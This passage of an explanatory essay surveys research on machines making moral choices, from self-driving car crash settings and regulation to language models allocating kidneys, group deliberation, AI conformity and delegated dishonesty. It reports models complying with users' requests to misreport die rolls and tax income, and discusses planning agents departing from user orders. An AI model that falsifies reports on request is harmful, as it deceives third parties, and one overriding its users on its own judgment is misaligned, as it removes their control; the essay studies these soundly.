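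In the last row, the car spares its passenger a 10% risk by taking a course that is certain to kill a pedestrian. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this. They think each legal system should limit how selfish a setting can be, and that a manufacturer whose knob allows an illegal setting should share the liability. Insurers would presumably charge passengers more for choosing selfish settings.

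Part of Contissa and colleagues' case for the knob is legal. In many countries, the defence of necessity excuses a person who harms somebody else to escape a serious and immediate danger. It might protect a driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians to save his own life. A programmer who writes the same choice into software is in no danger, so courts would be less likely to excuse him. The knob returns the decision to the person whose life is at stake. But the defence normally requires a present danger, and a passenger may turn the knob in a parked car with plenty of time to think. Contissa and colleagues accept that this time to think has some legal effect. Someone who chose the car's behaviour in advance cannot say, as a driver can, that he merely failed to steer away from a group of people.

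Even the impartial setting leaves open how to weigh risks to different people. Suppose that going straight gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of death, and swerving gives each of three bystanders a 60% chance. Minimising expected deaths means going straight (0.9 deaths against 1.8). Derek Leben's proposed algorithm, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, compares only the risks to whoever would be worst off under each option, so it would swerve, because a 60% risk is better than a 90% risk. Contissa and colleagues find this hard to accept, since someone who didn't know which of the four people she was would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car went straight and a 45% chance if it swerved.

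### Why selfish settings could make everyone less safe

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that the state should require the same setting in every car. They think letting people choose their own settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off.

Take two car owners, Priya and Tom, with Tom standing in for everyone else on the road. In every dilemma, one person is alone in a car and three are on foot, and everybody is equally likely to be in any of the four positions. Priya is therefore three times as likely to be one of the pedestrians as to be the passenger. Say that each year she has a one-in-a-million chance of being the passenger and a three-in-a-million chance of being a pedestrian in front of Tom's car, and that Tom's chances mirror hers. An impartial car sacrifices its passenger and a self-protective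 car hits the pedestrians. The table gives each owner's yearly risk of death per million, with Priya's first (the numbers are invented):

| | Tom's car is impartial | Tom's car is self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| **Priya's car is impartial** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Priya's car is self-protective** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Whatever Tom chooses, Priya is safer with the self-protective setting. It lowers her risk from 1 to 0 if his car is impartial, and from 4 to 3 if it isn't. Tom reasons the same way, so both end up with a risk of 3, when impartial settings in both cars would have given them a risk of 1. Promises don't help much, because each of them gains by breaking theirs. Gogoll and Müller expect even people who start with an impartial setting to switch once they notice others taking advantage of them. They conclude that the government should bind manufacturers to a single standard, "Minimize the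 harm for all people affected!"

Pan (2022) gives a smaller example in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides about their paper. Three people travel in two cars, and the expected number of deaths is 1 under the common setting and 1.5 under selfish ones. The figures make sense if only one car can escape. A common rule would save the car with two people in it, whereas selfish settings would leave the result to chance, raising each person's risk from one in three to one in two.

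Suppose that Priya's switch to self-protection lowers her own risk by *b* and raises Tom's by *c*. Each owner then has a risk of *b* if both are impartial, and *c* if both protect themselves. Selfish settings therefore leave both worse off only when *c* is greater than *b*, and people are tempted to choose them only when *b* is greater than zero.

People's habits also matter, because the example assumes that everyone changes places. A commuter who always rides alone and almost never walks might have a risk of 1 if all cars were impartial but only 0.5 if all were self-protective. The common setting would make her worse off, while a pedestrian who never uses a car could only gain from it. The state could still justify the rule by the total number of lives it saves, but it could no longer tell the commuter that the rule was good for her. Rawls's complaint about the separateness of persons, which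 had limited force in liver allocation, would be harder to answer here.

### What people say they would choose

Gogoll and Müller's argument also depends on many owners putting themselves first. The best-known evidence on this comes from six online surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran in 2015 with 1,928 participants in the United States. They published the results in *Science* in 2016 as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save only one pedestrian.

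Participants were much less keen to own such a car. In the last survey, 393 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a self-driving car. The median was 59 for a car without government rules on sacrificing passengers and 21 for one that the government required to minimise deaths.

Edmond Awad and colleagues used a website called the Moral Machine to study a different question, whom a car should spare, and described the results in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors saw pairs of unavoidable crashes, with victims who differed in number, age, sex, social status and other respects, and picked the crash they found more acceptable. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly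 Asian countries.

The Moral Machine's volunteers don't represent their countries, and the website's format forced them to favor some people over others. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that when they added the option of treating people equally, most participants chose it for characteristics such as sex and social status. A strong preference on the Moral Machine may therefore show only whom people favor when they can't choose equal treatment.

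Other researchers moved away from written dilemmas. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), participants drove a car in virtual reality and chose which of two lanes to stay in, mostly sparing the larger group. Krügel and a colleague later showed 1,807 people in a representative German survey an interactive picture of ordinary traffic and asked how a self-driving car should position itself. Participants accepted some risk to themselves to make other road users safer. The researchers suggest that private and public interest may conflict less when people choose between risks than when they choose between certain deaths.

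A little concern for others can be enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. Switching to self-protection lowers Priya's risk by 1 and raises Tom's by 3. If she gives his risk more than a third of the weight she gives her own, she will choose the impartial setting even if no law requires it. On the smooth knob, that means giving her own life a weight below 0.75.

The reluctance to buy a regulated car is a bigger problem for a common setting. Contissa and colleagues warn that people might refuse impartial cars altogether and lose the general safety benefits of automation. Suppose that human drivers would kill 100 people a year in some region. If self-driving cars did all the driving, they would kill 10 with the impartial setting and 11 with selfish ones. If 60% of traffic is self-driving when owners can choose, about 47 people die each year. If mandating the impartial setting cuts that share to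 20%, 82 people die. The mandate makes each self-driving car slightly safer for the public, but about 35 more people die each year because humans do more of the driving.

These figures are invented, and the survey answers are poor evidence about real sales. Hardly any of the 2015 participants could have ridden in a self-driving car, and the questions drew their attention to a way of dying that a buyer might otherwise never consider.

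### Whether the car acts for its user or for the regulator

People could disagree about crash settings even if every owner were unselfish. In *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, a talk on decision theory, Thoma imagines a self-driving bus heading towards ten people. Swerving left would certainly save one of them, while swerving right would have a 50% chance of saving three and a 50% chance of saving nobody.

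Swerving right saves 1.5 people on average, so software that maximises expected lives saved will do that. A careful human driver might prefer to save one person for sure. Thoma thinks that this caution is neither clearly irrational nor clearly immoral. But a rule for many buses looks different:

| | Always save one for certain | Always take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| The choice comes up once | 1 saved | 1.5 saved on average, with a 50% chance of saving nobody |
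| The choice comes up 100 times | 100 saved | 150 saved on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100 |

Over 100 independent cases, the gamble will almost certainly save more people. Most drivers will never face the choice, while a designer or regulator settles all 100 cases by writing one rule. Thoma calls the question of whether the car should choose on behalf of its user or the regulator the "moral proxy problem". As the user's proxy, the car should perhaps share the user's caution, but as the regulator's proxy it should take the gamble every time.

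The same problem can arise in more ordinary driving. In another of Thoma's cases, a car approaches a person standing beside a broken-down vehicle. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the person stumbles into the road and dies. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A driver who most fears the worst outcome would stay in lane. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people, while changing lanes would kill about 200.

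Thoma finds reasons both for and against letting users choose. People reasonably disagree about risk, so the state and companies such as Google have a reason not to impose one attitude on everyone. Users also have to live with the memory of what their cars did. But designers are deciding many cases at once, and building in each user's caution would require them to ignore a nearly certain loss of life. Sharing responsibility between users and designers doesn't resolve this, because they would still have to decide whether to look at one case or at all of them together.

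The regulator's view seems stronger once we consider the people at risk. A road user who doesn't know whether she will be standing beside a broken-down car or riding in the next lane is less likely to die if cars change lanes. Her interest in staying alive seems more important than a stranger's wish to avoid a bad gamble. But the argument depends on the cases being independent, as Thoma specifies. Thousands of cars may run the same software, and if it misjudges the speed of approaching cars, it will do so repeatedly, so the errors will add up instead of averaging out.

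### Choosing before anyone knows who will die

Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that engineers should not always program a machine to do what a person ought to do in the same situation, because engineers choose before anyone knows who the victims will be.

Their main example involves a medical robot and three unconscious patients with different blood types. The patients have a disease that will soon take one of three equally likely forms. Each form is harmless to the patient with one of the blood types and kills the other two. A drug would cure those two but kill the patient who would have survived. The robot must give the drug to all three patients or to none.

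Once the form of the disease is known, a doctor who gives the drug knowingly kills a particular patient who would have lived. Most people think that is wrong, even though the drug saves the other two. But suppose the doctor has to program the robot before the disease develops. Programming it to give the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from two in three to one in three, so all three have a reason to want it. Francis and Karhu conclude that the doctor may program the robot to do something she may not do herself later.

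They defend this by imagining a separate dose for each patient. A doctor who didn't know the form of the disease could give the first patient his dose, since it would halve his risk, just as a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on someone who would probably die without it. The same applies to the second and third patients, and giving all three doses has the same effect as giving the single drug.

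For cars, this supports an impartial setting that engineers install before anyone knows who will be inside the car and who will be in front of it. The argument works best if the setting lowers everyone's risk, so commuters who never walk are a problem here too, because the setting may not lower theirs.

Johann Frick, another philosopher, holds that a procedure is acceptable only if people could justify each step to everyone at the time it is taken, including steps that a machine carries out. The robot's last step would fail this test. Francis and Karhu reply that a machine is not a moral agent, so only the human decision to program it needs a justification. They admit that benefiting everyone in advance may not always be enough to justify that decision. In an example from Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, a town fits its ambulances with brakes that won't stop for a pedestrian if stopping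 would cause more than one patient on board to die. The brakes might improve every resident's chances of survival, but many people would still object to them.

Overrides also raise a problem. If the doctor could stop the robot after learning who would die, she would seem obliged to do so, which would make programming it pointless. Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to machines that nobody can interfere with. Alternatively, they compare the program to a fair lottery, whose result people should respect even if they would not have chosen it directly. Either answer counts against an emergency button that lets passengers change the setting when they see a crash coming. Such a button would again let passengers make the selfish choice that a common setting is meant to prevent.

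The philosopher Linda Eggert studies what she calls autonomised harming, in which an algorithm decides whether to harm and whom. She points out that a machine may also have less freedom than a person. Morality doesn't normally require people to give up their lives to save five strangers, so individuals may favour themselves to some extent. A state, however, has to treat its citizens' lives as equally valuable. If the state writes the rules, a car may have to leave its passenger unprotected even where he would have been allowed to protect himself.

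Eggert also thinks there is a moral reason not to give such decisions to software at all. She argues that people owe it to each other to entrust moral judgements only to agents that can recognise a choice as a moral one and want to get it right, and software can do neither. She doesn't think this reason is decisive, because automation might save many lives. She also rejects the idea that a world with more deaths could be better because it had fewer responsibility gaps.

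Her argument seems weaker for crashes than for criminal sentences, which a judge can take days to consider. A driver with half a second to react has little chance to exercise moral judgement. The engineers and regulators who write the rule have much more time, and they can care about getting it right.

### Rare crashes and ordinary risks

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović would avoid the choice by giving cars no rule for preferring one life to another. He argues that selfish settings use other people merely as means to the passenger's survival. He argues that a single setting for all cars also uses people merely as means, in this case for the sake of the majority, and takes a serious moral decision away from the individual. He also argues against programmed sacrifice on utilitarian grounds, because people feel fear and distrust when they know an institution may kill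 them to save others.

But a car without such a rule still has to steer and brake. If its engineers program it to brake in a straight line whenever a crash is unavoidable, the people directly in front will bear the risk. That may be a good rule, since it is simple and predictable, but it affects who gets hurt.

A more practical objection is that these dilemmas almost never happen. For one to occur, a car has to face two deadly options, recognise both in time, and still have enough control to choose between them. A car that slows down earlier will usually avoid the situation. This is a good reason to put more engineering effort into brakes and sensors than into moral theory, but it doesn't remove the need for a rule. Francis and Karhu suppose that each car has a 0.01% chance of ever facing a certain kind of dilemma. A company that sells 100,000 cars would then expect about ten such cases,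 and the chance of none is about 0.0045%.

Crashes in which the setting matters are rare, which also weakens the case for letting each owner choose it. An owner who will almost certainly never need the setting loses very little under a common rule.

Krügel and his co-author point out that cars share out risk far more often in ordinary traffic. When a car overtakes a cyclist while a lorry approaches from the other direction, giving the cyclist more room makes her safer but puts the car's passengers at greater risk. Thousands of such manoeuvres may happen without a death, but the distance the software sets affects who is hurt when something eventually goes wrong. Braking hard doesn't avoid the choice of who bears the risk, because it can endanger people in the car behind.

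### What regulators have decided

Germany's transport ministry appointed an ethics commission, which reported in 2017. Bracanović quotes the commission's principle that "human lives must not be 'offset' against each other" and its rejection of sacrificing one person to save several. The commission also worried that the state would be paternalistic if it prescribed the correct choice in life-or-death situations. Yet it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable. The two positions are compatible if what matters is whether anyone yet knows who the victims will be, as Francis and Karhu argue.

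Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required self-driving vehicles to give human life the highest priority and has forbidden them to weigh people by personal characteristics when they cannot avoid endangering someone. The vehicles therefore cannot consider characteristics such as age and sex, which visitors to the Moral Machine had to compare.

The European Union's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban, and also forbid a vehicle from prioritising the protection of people inside it over that of people outside. This rules out the egoistic end of the knob but doesn't require cars to minimise deaths, so it is more limited than the standard Gogoll and Müller wanted. Manufacturers still choose much of the objective.

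Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the Act doesn't specify whose life should come first. In the United States, federal regulators asked manufacturers in their 2016 guidance to address ethical conflicts between road users, but dropped the item from the 2017 version.

No carmaker appears to sell a car with an ethical knob. Many of the cars that now carry passengers without a driver are taxis, whose operators control the software. Tesla offers owners a more modest choice in its driver-assistance system, which a person must still supervise. Drivers can pick from several profiles, including a gentle one called Chill and a faster one called Mad Max, which changes lanes more often. Tesla presents these as driving styles, but driving faster and changing lanes more often can also put other people at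 greater risk, and those people have no say in the driver's choice.

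## Language models asked to make moral choices

Engineers can write down the rule a self-driving car will follow in a crash, but nobody writes such a rule for a chatbot before a user asks it which of two patients should get a kidney. A language model, the software behind a chatbot, learns from a vast collection of text to predict what comes next. Its maker then trains it further to give answers that people rate highly. Any moral priorities in its answers come from this training. Critics can look up the formula behind the British liver ranking, but a language model has no such formula for its priorities, so researchers have to infer them from its choices.

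### Who gets the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models imaginary choices between two patients who both needed the only available kidney. Earlier researchers had put the same choices to people. The models, all now old, included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Google's Gemini and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

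The first experiment described patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Nine of the 14 choices varied only one attribute, and the other five mixed them. Each model answered the whole set 60 times. When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly agreed with the human majority, picking the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Dependants caused more disagreement. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked patients with fewer dependants, the opposite of what most people did. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models picked patients with more dependants when nothing else differed, but disagreed with the majority when age or drinking also differed.

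In a second experiment, patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These attributes gave eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, which 289 people had already judged. People generally put age ahead of drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Some models gave one attribute absolute priority. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering, because a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. People were more flexible, and might choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

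The models disagreed with the public most on questions that also divided the public. When one patient was better placed in every respect, over 90% of people usually agreed on whom to choose, and the models gave the same answer. In contested cases, most models often picked the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, and less to time already spent waiting. These weights look somewhat utilitarian, but a lexical ordering, in which lower-ranked factors only break ties, does not. A utilitarian who cared about age because the young have more years to gain would care about cancer for the same reason, and would weigh the two against each other.

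Dickerson and colleagues also let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing. People did this in many kinds of cases, but the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin more than any other model, though still much less often than people. Offering other ways to avoid choosing, such as "I need more information", made little difference.

Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (September 2026) described the research as comparing chatbots with "human doctors". According to ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026), however, the people in the earlier studies had no specified medical training, so we can't tell from the results whether a transplant surgeon would disagree with a chatbot.

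### Whether a model should disagree with itself

In the first experiment, 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice. For eight of the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. The comparison sets many different people against one model answering repeatedly, and a single person asked 60 times would probably be consistent too. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison, arguing that a hospital would also put its questions to one model repeatedly, so a single view would replace a range of human opinion.

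But consistency is also one of the main reasons for using a decision system. Even if 17% of surgeons would give the kidney to the older of two patients, software shouldn't necessarily do so 17% of the time. Disagreement matters more when people are choosing the rule the system will follow. A committee that consulted a chatbot at that stage would get a confident answer and might not realise that a sizeable minority of the public rejects it.

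Further training on 3,960 choices by 132 people helped four smaller models to some extent. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 58% of those people's other choices before the training and 77% after it. A decision tree, a far simpler model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% on the same data. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

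### Groups of models

A cautious user might ask several models to confer on a moral choice. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested this with six models. Each model first rated alone, on a scale of 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds, trying to agree, and each copy rated it again after the discussion.

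Groups gave higher ratings than single models. In a regression on the ratings, being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by e^β, where β is the coefficient for being in a group. Across all the dilemmas, β was 0.31. In "personal" dilemmas, where someone must harm a person directly, such as by pushing one person to save five, β was 0.594, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If a single model had a 50% chance of rating such an act above 4, a group would have a chance of about 64%. In "impersonal" dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several, groups' ratings did not differ significantly from those of single models.

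The size of the shift varied a good deal between models:

| Model | β, group compared with single model | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) | 0.57 | 1.8 |

Groups of people shift in the same direction, so a human committee isn't a neutral standard either, but the reasons seem to differ. According to one earlier study, people in groups become more sensitive to consequences but care about moral rules as much as before. Keshmirian and colleagues found that groups of some models gave less weight to the rules, while groups of other models became more impartial between strangers and people close to the decision-maker. These are different changes, since a person who gives half her income to distant strangers may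 still refuse to push anyone off a bridge.

Several copies of one model are a poor substitute for a second opinion when used as a safeguard. A safety test of the model alone wouldn't show how a group of its copies would answer.

### Who people want to decide, and whom they follow

Early research suggested that people don't want machines to make moral decisions. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of this aversion, covering driving, law, medicine and war. Participants objected partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. Their aversion persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well, but weakened when the machine only gave advice.

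*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people object less to a machine that enforces moral rules than to one that makes them. In the study, 302 Americans were asked to imagine a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. Half read that the company had adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them. The others read that it had no standards and needed someone to set them. Participants then rated whether a person or an AI system would produce the more ethical result, on a slider from 0 (the person) to 100 (the AI). The average was 47 for applying the rules, which is close to an even split, and 34 for making them, which clearly favours the person. In De Mul's terms, people were more willing to delegate the means than the goal.

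In four other experiments, people rated companies more highly when an AI system rather than an executive enforced the rules. At an imaginary bank, for instance, the ratings averaged 5.2 out of 7 with the AI and 4.2 with the executive. But participants had read that the bank paid its executives according to profit. They may have distrusted a person with a bonus at stake, and might have rated the bank just as highly if a salaried inspector had enforced the rules.

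While these studies asked people who ought to decide, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people do when a machine answers first. Its method came from Solomon Asch, a psychologist who showed in the 1950s that many people will repeat a group's plainly wrong answer. The experiment had 165 participants and 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. A control group answered without outside influence. Another group joined a video call with six people who secretly worked for the researchers and all gave the same scripted answer. The remaining participants heard recordings of a synthetic voice, played by an assistant, which they took to be an AI system. The voice either gave only its answer or added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer was one most people would find wrong.

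The researchers scored how far each participant's answers were from the script, so a lower score means more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. Adding reasons lowered the AI's average by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. The AI with reasons and the human group didn't differ significantly, but the experiment had only about 40 people in each condition, too few to show that they were equally influential.

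Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, which suggests that people went along with the group to avoid standing out. The figure was under 3% with either version of the AI. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people who heard the AI's reasons had changed their minds.

The AI's two-sentence justifications may well have persuaded participants, but it isn't clear that it mattered much that an AI gave them. The human group gave answers without reasons, and no other condition had people give reasons, so the same justifications might have been just as persuasive coming from a person. The paper is also confusing about which kind of choice the script favored. It calls the scripted answers deontological, yet one of its sample justifications recommends the option that "preserves more lives".

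Both kinds of result could be true, because people can think that machines shouldn't make moral decisions and still accept an argument from one, especially if the final answer still seems to be their own. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons insisted on having decided entirely alone. Venerina and colleagues cite earlier work by Krügel and colleagues, which found that people who took moral advice from ChatGPT underestimated how much it had influenced them. Limiting machines to advice, which made them more acceptable to Bigman and Gray's participants, may therefore leave people with less control than they think. Officials who use risk scores can show a similar deference, known as automation bias.

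### Delegating a lie

People may also use a machine to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a task that psychologists have used hundreds of times. A participant sees a die roll, reports the number and receives that many cents. Over ten rolls, everyone saw the same numbers, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

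In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. In the second, 801 people took part, and those with access to the program could choose whether to use it. About half did. The results were nearly the same in both:

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Rules | Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
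| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how openly people had to ask for a lie. Someone who writes a rule must tell the program to report a six when the die shows a one, while someone who turns a dial towards profit only states a goal and leaves the program to work out the false reports. The researchers hadn't expected that honesty would also drop when people wrote explicit rules.

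The 15% figure is close to what random choice would produce. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the "accuracy" end counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have had about a 14% chance of being honest. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial. But those checks don't rule out that some people picked a middle setting without thinking of it as a lie. That would also be worrying, because many real systems ask users for goals instead of rules.

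In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and were no more likely to ask for it from the machine than from the person. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people, who would earn more by following them, and to four language models. When an instruction asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 followed it 79% of the time, while about half of the human agents refused.

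A fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully.

The researchers also added warnings to the models' instructions. General reminders about honesty had little effect on the three newer models in the die-roll task. A direct ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. This is hard to use widely because someone would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty and write a ban for it. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

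Delegation has made people less generous even without machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could choose someone to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away. But in the paper's own experiment, a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative. Deciding on a strategy in advance may help people keep to a plan that benefits everyone. In the die-roll task, by contrast, people could gain only a few cents or a clearer conscience by delegating.

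### Software that departs from its orders

A language model that refused to falsify the die rolls would be overriding its user, whereas in the other cases here people override the system. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies when software should depart from an order, using five planning programs, none of them a language model. Each program controlled a rescue vehicle on a simulated grid with five people in danger, one of whom the user had told it to save. The vehicle could carry two people and had to reach each person before a deadline. Entering a hazardous square broke a rule.

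The researchers ran every program on the same 1,000 random maps. These are the results when hazardous squares didn't slow the vehicle down:

| Program | Behaviour | Saved the assigned person |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Follows the order and ignores everything else | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Also picks up people nearby if this raises its score | 63% |
| Deontic | Follows the order but avoids hazards | 81% |
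| Utilitarian-deontic | Picks up people nearby and avoids hazards | 51% |
| Dutiful | Does the same, but only if it can still reach the assigned person in time | 81% |

The utilitarian program does badly partly because it looks only as far ahead as the next pickup. It gains 50 points for picking someone up and loses 100 for a death, but if a detour means that the assigned person will die ten moves later, it leaves that death out of its calculation. A better utilitarian program would count the death and, in this simulation, might often behave like the dutiful program, which saved an average of 1.54 people per map, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic program.

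One reasonable limit on machine disobedience, suggested by the dutiful program, is that software may do more good than the user asked for as long as it still does what the user asked. That limit wouldn't help with the die rolls, where doing what the user asked is itself wrong and the software has to refuse outright. "Rebel" is a slightly misleading name for these programs, because each follows rules its designers wrote. When one departs from an order, the designers' values prevail over the user's, which raises a version of Thoma's question about whether a machine should act for its user or for somebody else.

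### Danaher's case for handing over tragic choices

When a machine makes a harmful choice, it can be hard to find anyone to blame. The user didn't make the choice, and the engineers may have had no way to predict it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Most of them treat it as a problem to fix, but John Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that it can sometimes be welcome.

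Danaher's argument starts from tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will fail one of them, however well she chooses. She may feel guilty for years, and the family may blame her. Danaher describes three ways to cope. People can deceive themselves into thinking the choice wasn't tragic, accept responsibility and bear the guilt and blame, or get someone else to choose, which normally moves the burden to that person. A machine feels no guilt, so giving it the choice could reduce the total burden. Danaher doesn't recommend this for every hard decision, and he accepts that responsibility is often valuable.

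The kidney experiments give him some support. People often took the coin flip when they could, and Hadi Hosseini, who led the research, told ETV Bharat that this may be because "they don't want to accept agency". But a coin is a better way to avoid choosing than a language model. Both relieve the person who would otherwise have to choose, but the coin gives the two patients an equal chance, while Llama 3.3 would always give the kidney to the lighter drinker. There is no reason to let a model favor one patient if their claims are balanced, and if they aren't, someone should be able to defend the model's choice.

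The die-roll experiments raise a different difficulty, because they suggest that a way of delegating that eases guilt over tragic choices could also ease it over ordinary wrongdoing, where guilt does some good. They don't refute Danaher, since lying for 25 cents isn't a tragic choice. But the person delegating would usually decide which kind of choice it was, and a manager who wants to cut staff has an incentive to call the decision tragic. It's also unclear whether delegation makes people feel better. Köbis and colleagues asked participants many questions about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers.

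Responsibility also matters to people other than the one who bears it. The family of the patient who didn't get the ventilator may want somebody to explain the decision and answer for it. Danaher considers how blame harms the doctor, but the family could also lose something if nobody is answerable.

### Becoming a recipient of moral decisions

Danaher is also one of the main sources of the opposite worry. In *The rise of the robots and the crisis of moral patiency* (2019), he distinguished moral agents, who make moral decisions and answer for them, from moral patients, who are affected by those decisions. Most people are both. He warned that if machines take over more of the deciding, people may come to act mainly as patients, looked after by systems whose choices they don't understand. The two arguments conflict if delegation becomes a habit, but not if machines make only a few tragic choices.

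After trying the die-roll and tax tasks both personally and by delegating them, 74% of participants said they would rather do them personally in future, including most of those who had cheated. Köbis and colleagues suggest that systems should always let people choose not to delegate, or make not delegating the default.

The conformity experiment is harder to interpret, because changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is an exercise of moral judgement, as when people take advice from a friend. The result is troubling because the researchers had picked answers that most people would reject, and a recording with a sentence or two of philosophy moved participants towards them. However, the researchers did not check whether the new opinions lasted until the next day.

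The human agents in the die-roll study provide better evidence for the worry. They did not choose their instructions and lost money by disobeying them, yet many refused to cheat. Organisations have always depended on such people, like the clerk who won't backdate a form. If software replaces the clerk, the manager is still a moral agent, but there is one fewer person who could stop him. This could happen even if the people giving instructions stay as honest as before.

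### What invented dilemmas leave out

No model in these experiments allocated a real organ. Dickerson and colleagues left out blood groups, tissue matching and the law to isolate value judgements. Their participants came mostly from rich Western countries. The majority view shows what those people favour, but it could be wrong, so a model whose choices about dependants differ from theirs may be following a bad moral rule or a good one.

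Another drawback of testing language models with trolley problems is that the models have probably learned from a great deal of text discussing the standard answers, because philosophers and journalists have written about the problems for decades. Rating a sacrifice 6 out of 7 is also very different from carrying one out. People's answers have a similar weakness, as the surveys about buying self-driving cars showed. The die-roll task is better in this respect because participants acted for real money, and earlier research has linked cheating in it to fare dodging on public transport.

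Invented cases are least useful for judging Danaher's two arguments. People who picked a patient in the kidney experiments didn't have to meet the other patient's family, so they didn't feel the burden that he thinks machines could relieve. An hour in a laboratory also couldn't show whether people lose the habit of making moral decisions. To find out, researchers would have to follow doctors or officials who make such choices at work, before and after software takes over part of the job.

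## Judges and child-protection screeners who may overrule a risk score

Researchers have studied the work of two groups of officials who see a software-generated risk score and may overrule it. Bail judges in the United States decide whether someone the police have arrested can go home before trial. Call screeners at child-protection agencies decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In the most detailed study of judges, most made worse decisions when they overruled the score, but research on screeners has found that they catch some of the software's mistakes.

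### How the scores are made and used

A judge at a bail hearing has to guess whether the defendant, if released, would return to court and avoid committing a new crime. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates both. Scientists funded by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built it from past records, according to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*. It uses nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It produces a score from one to six for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime.

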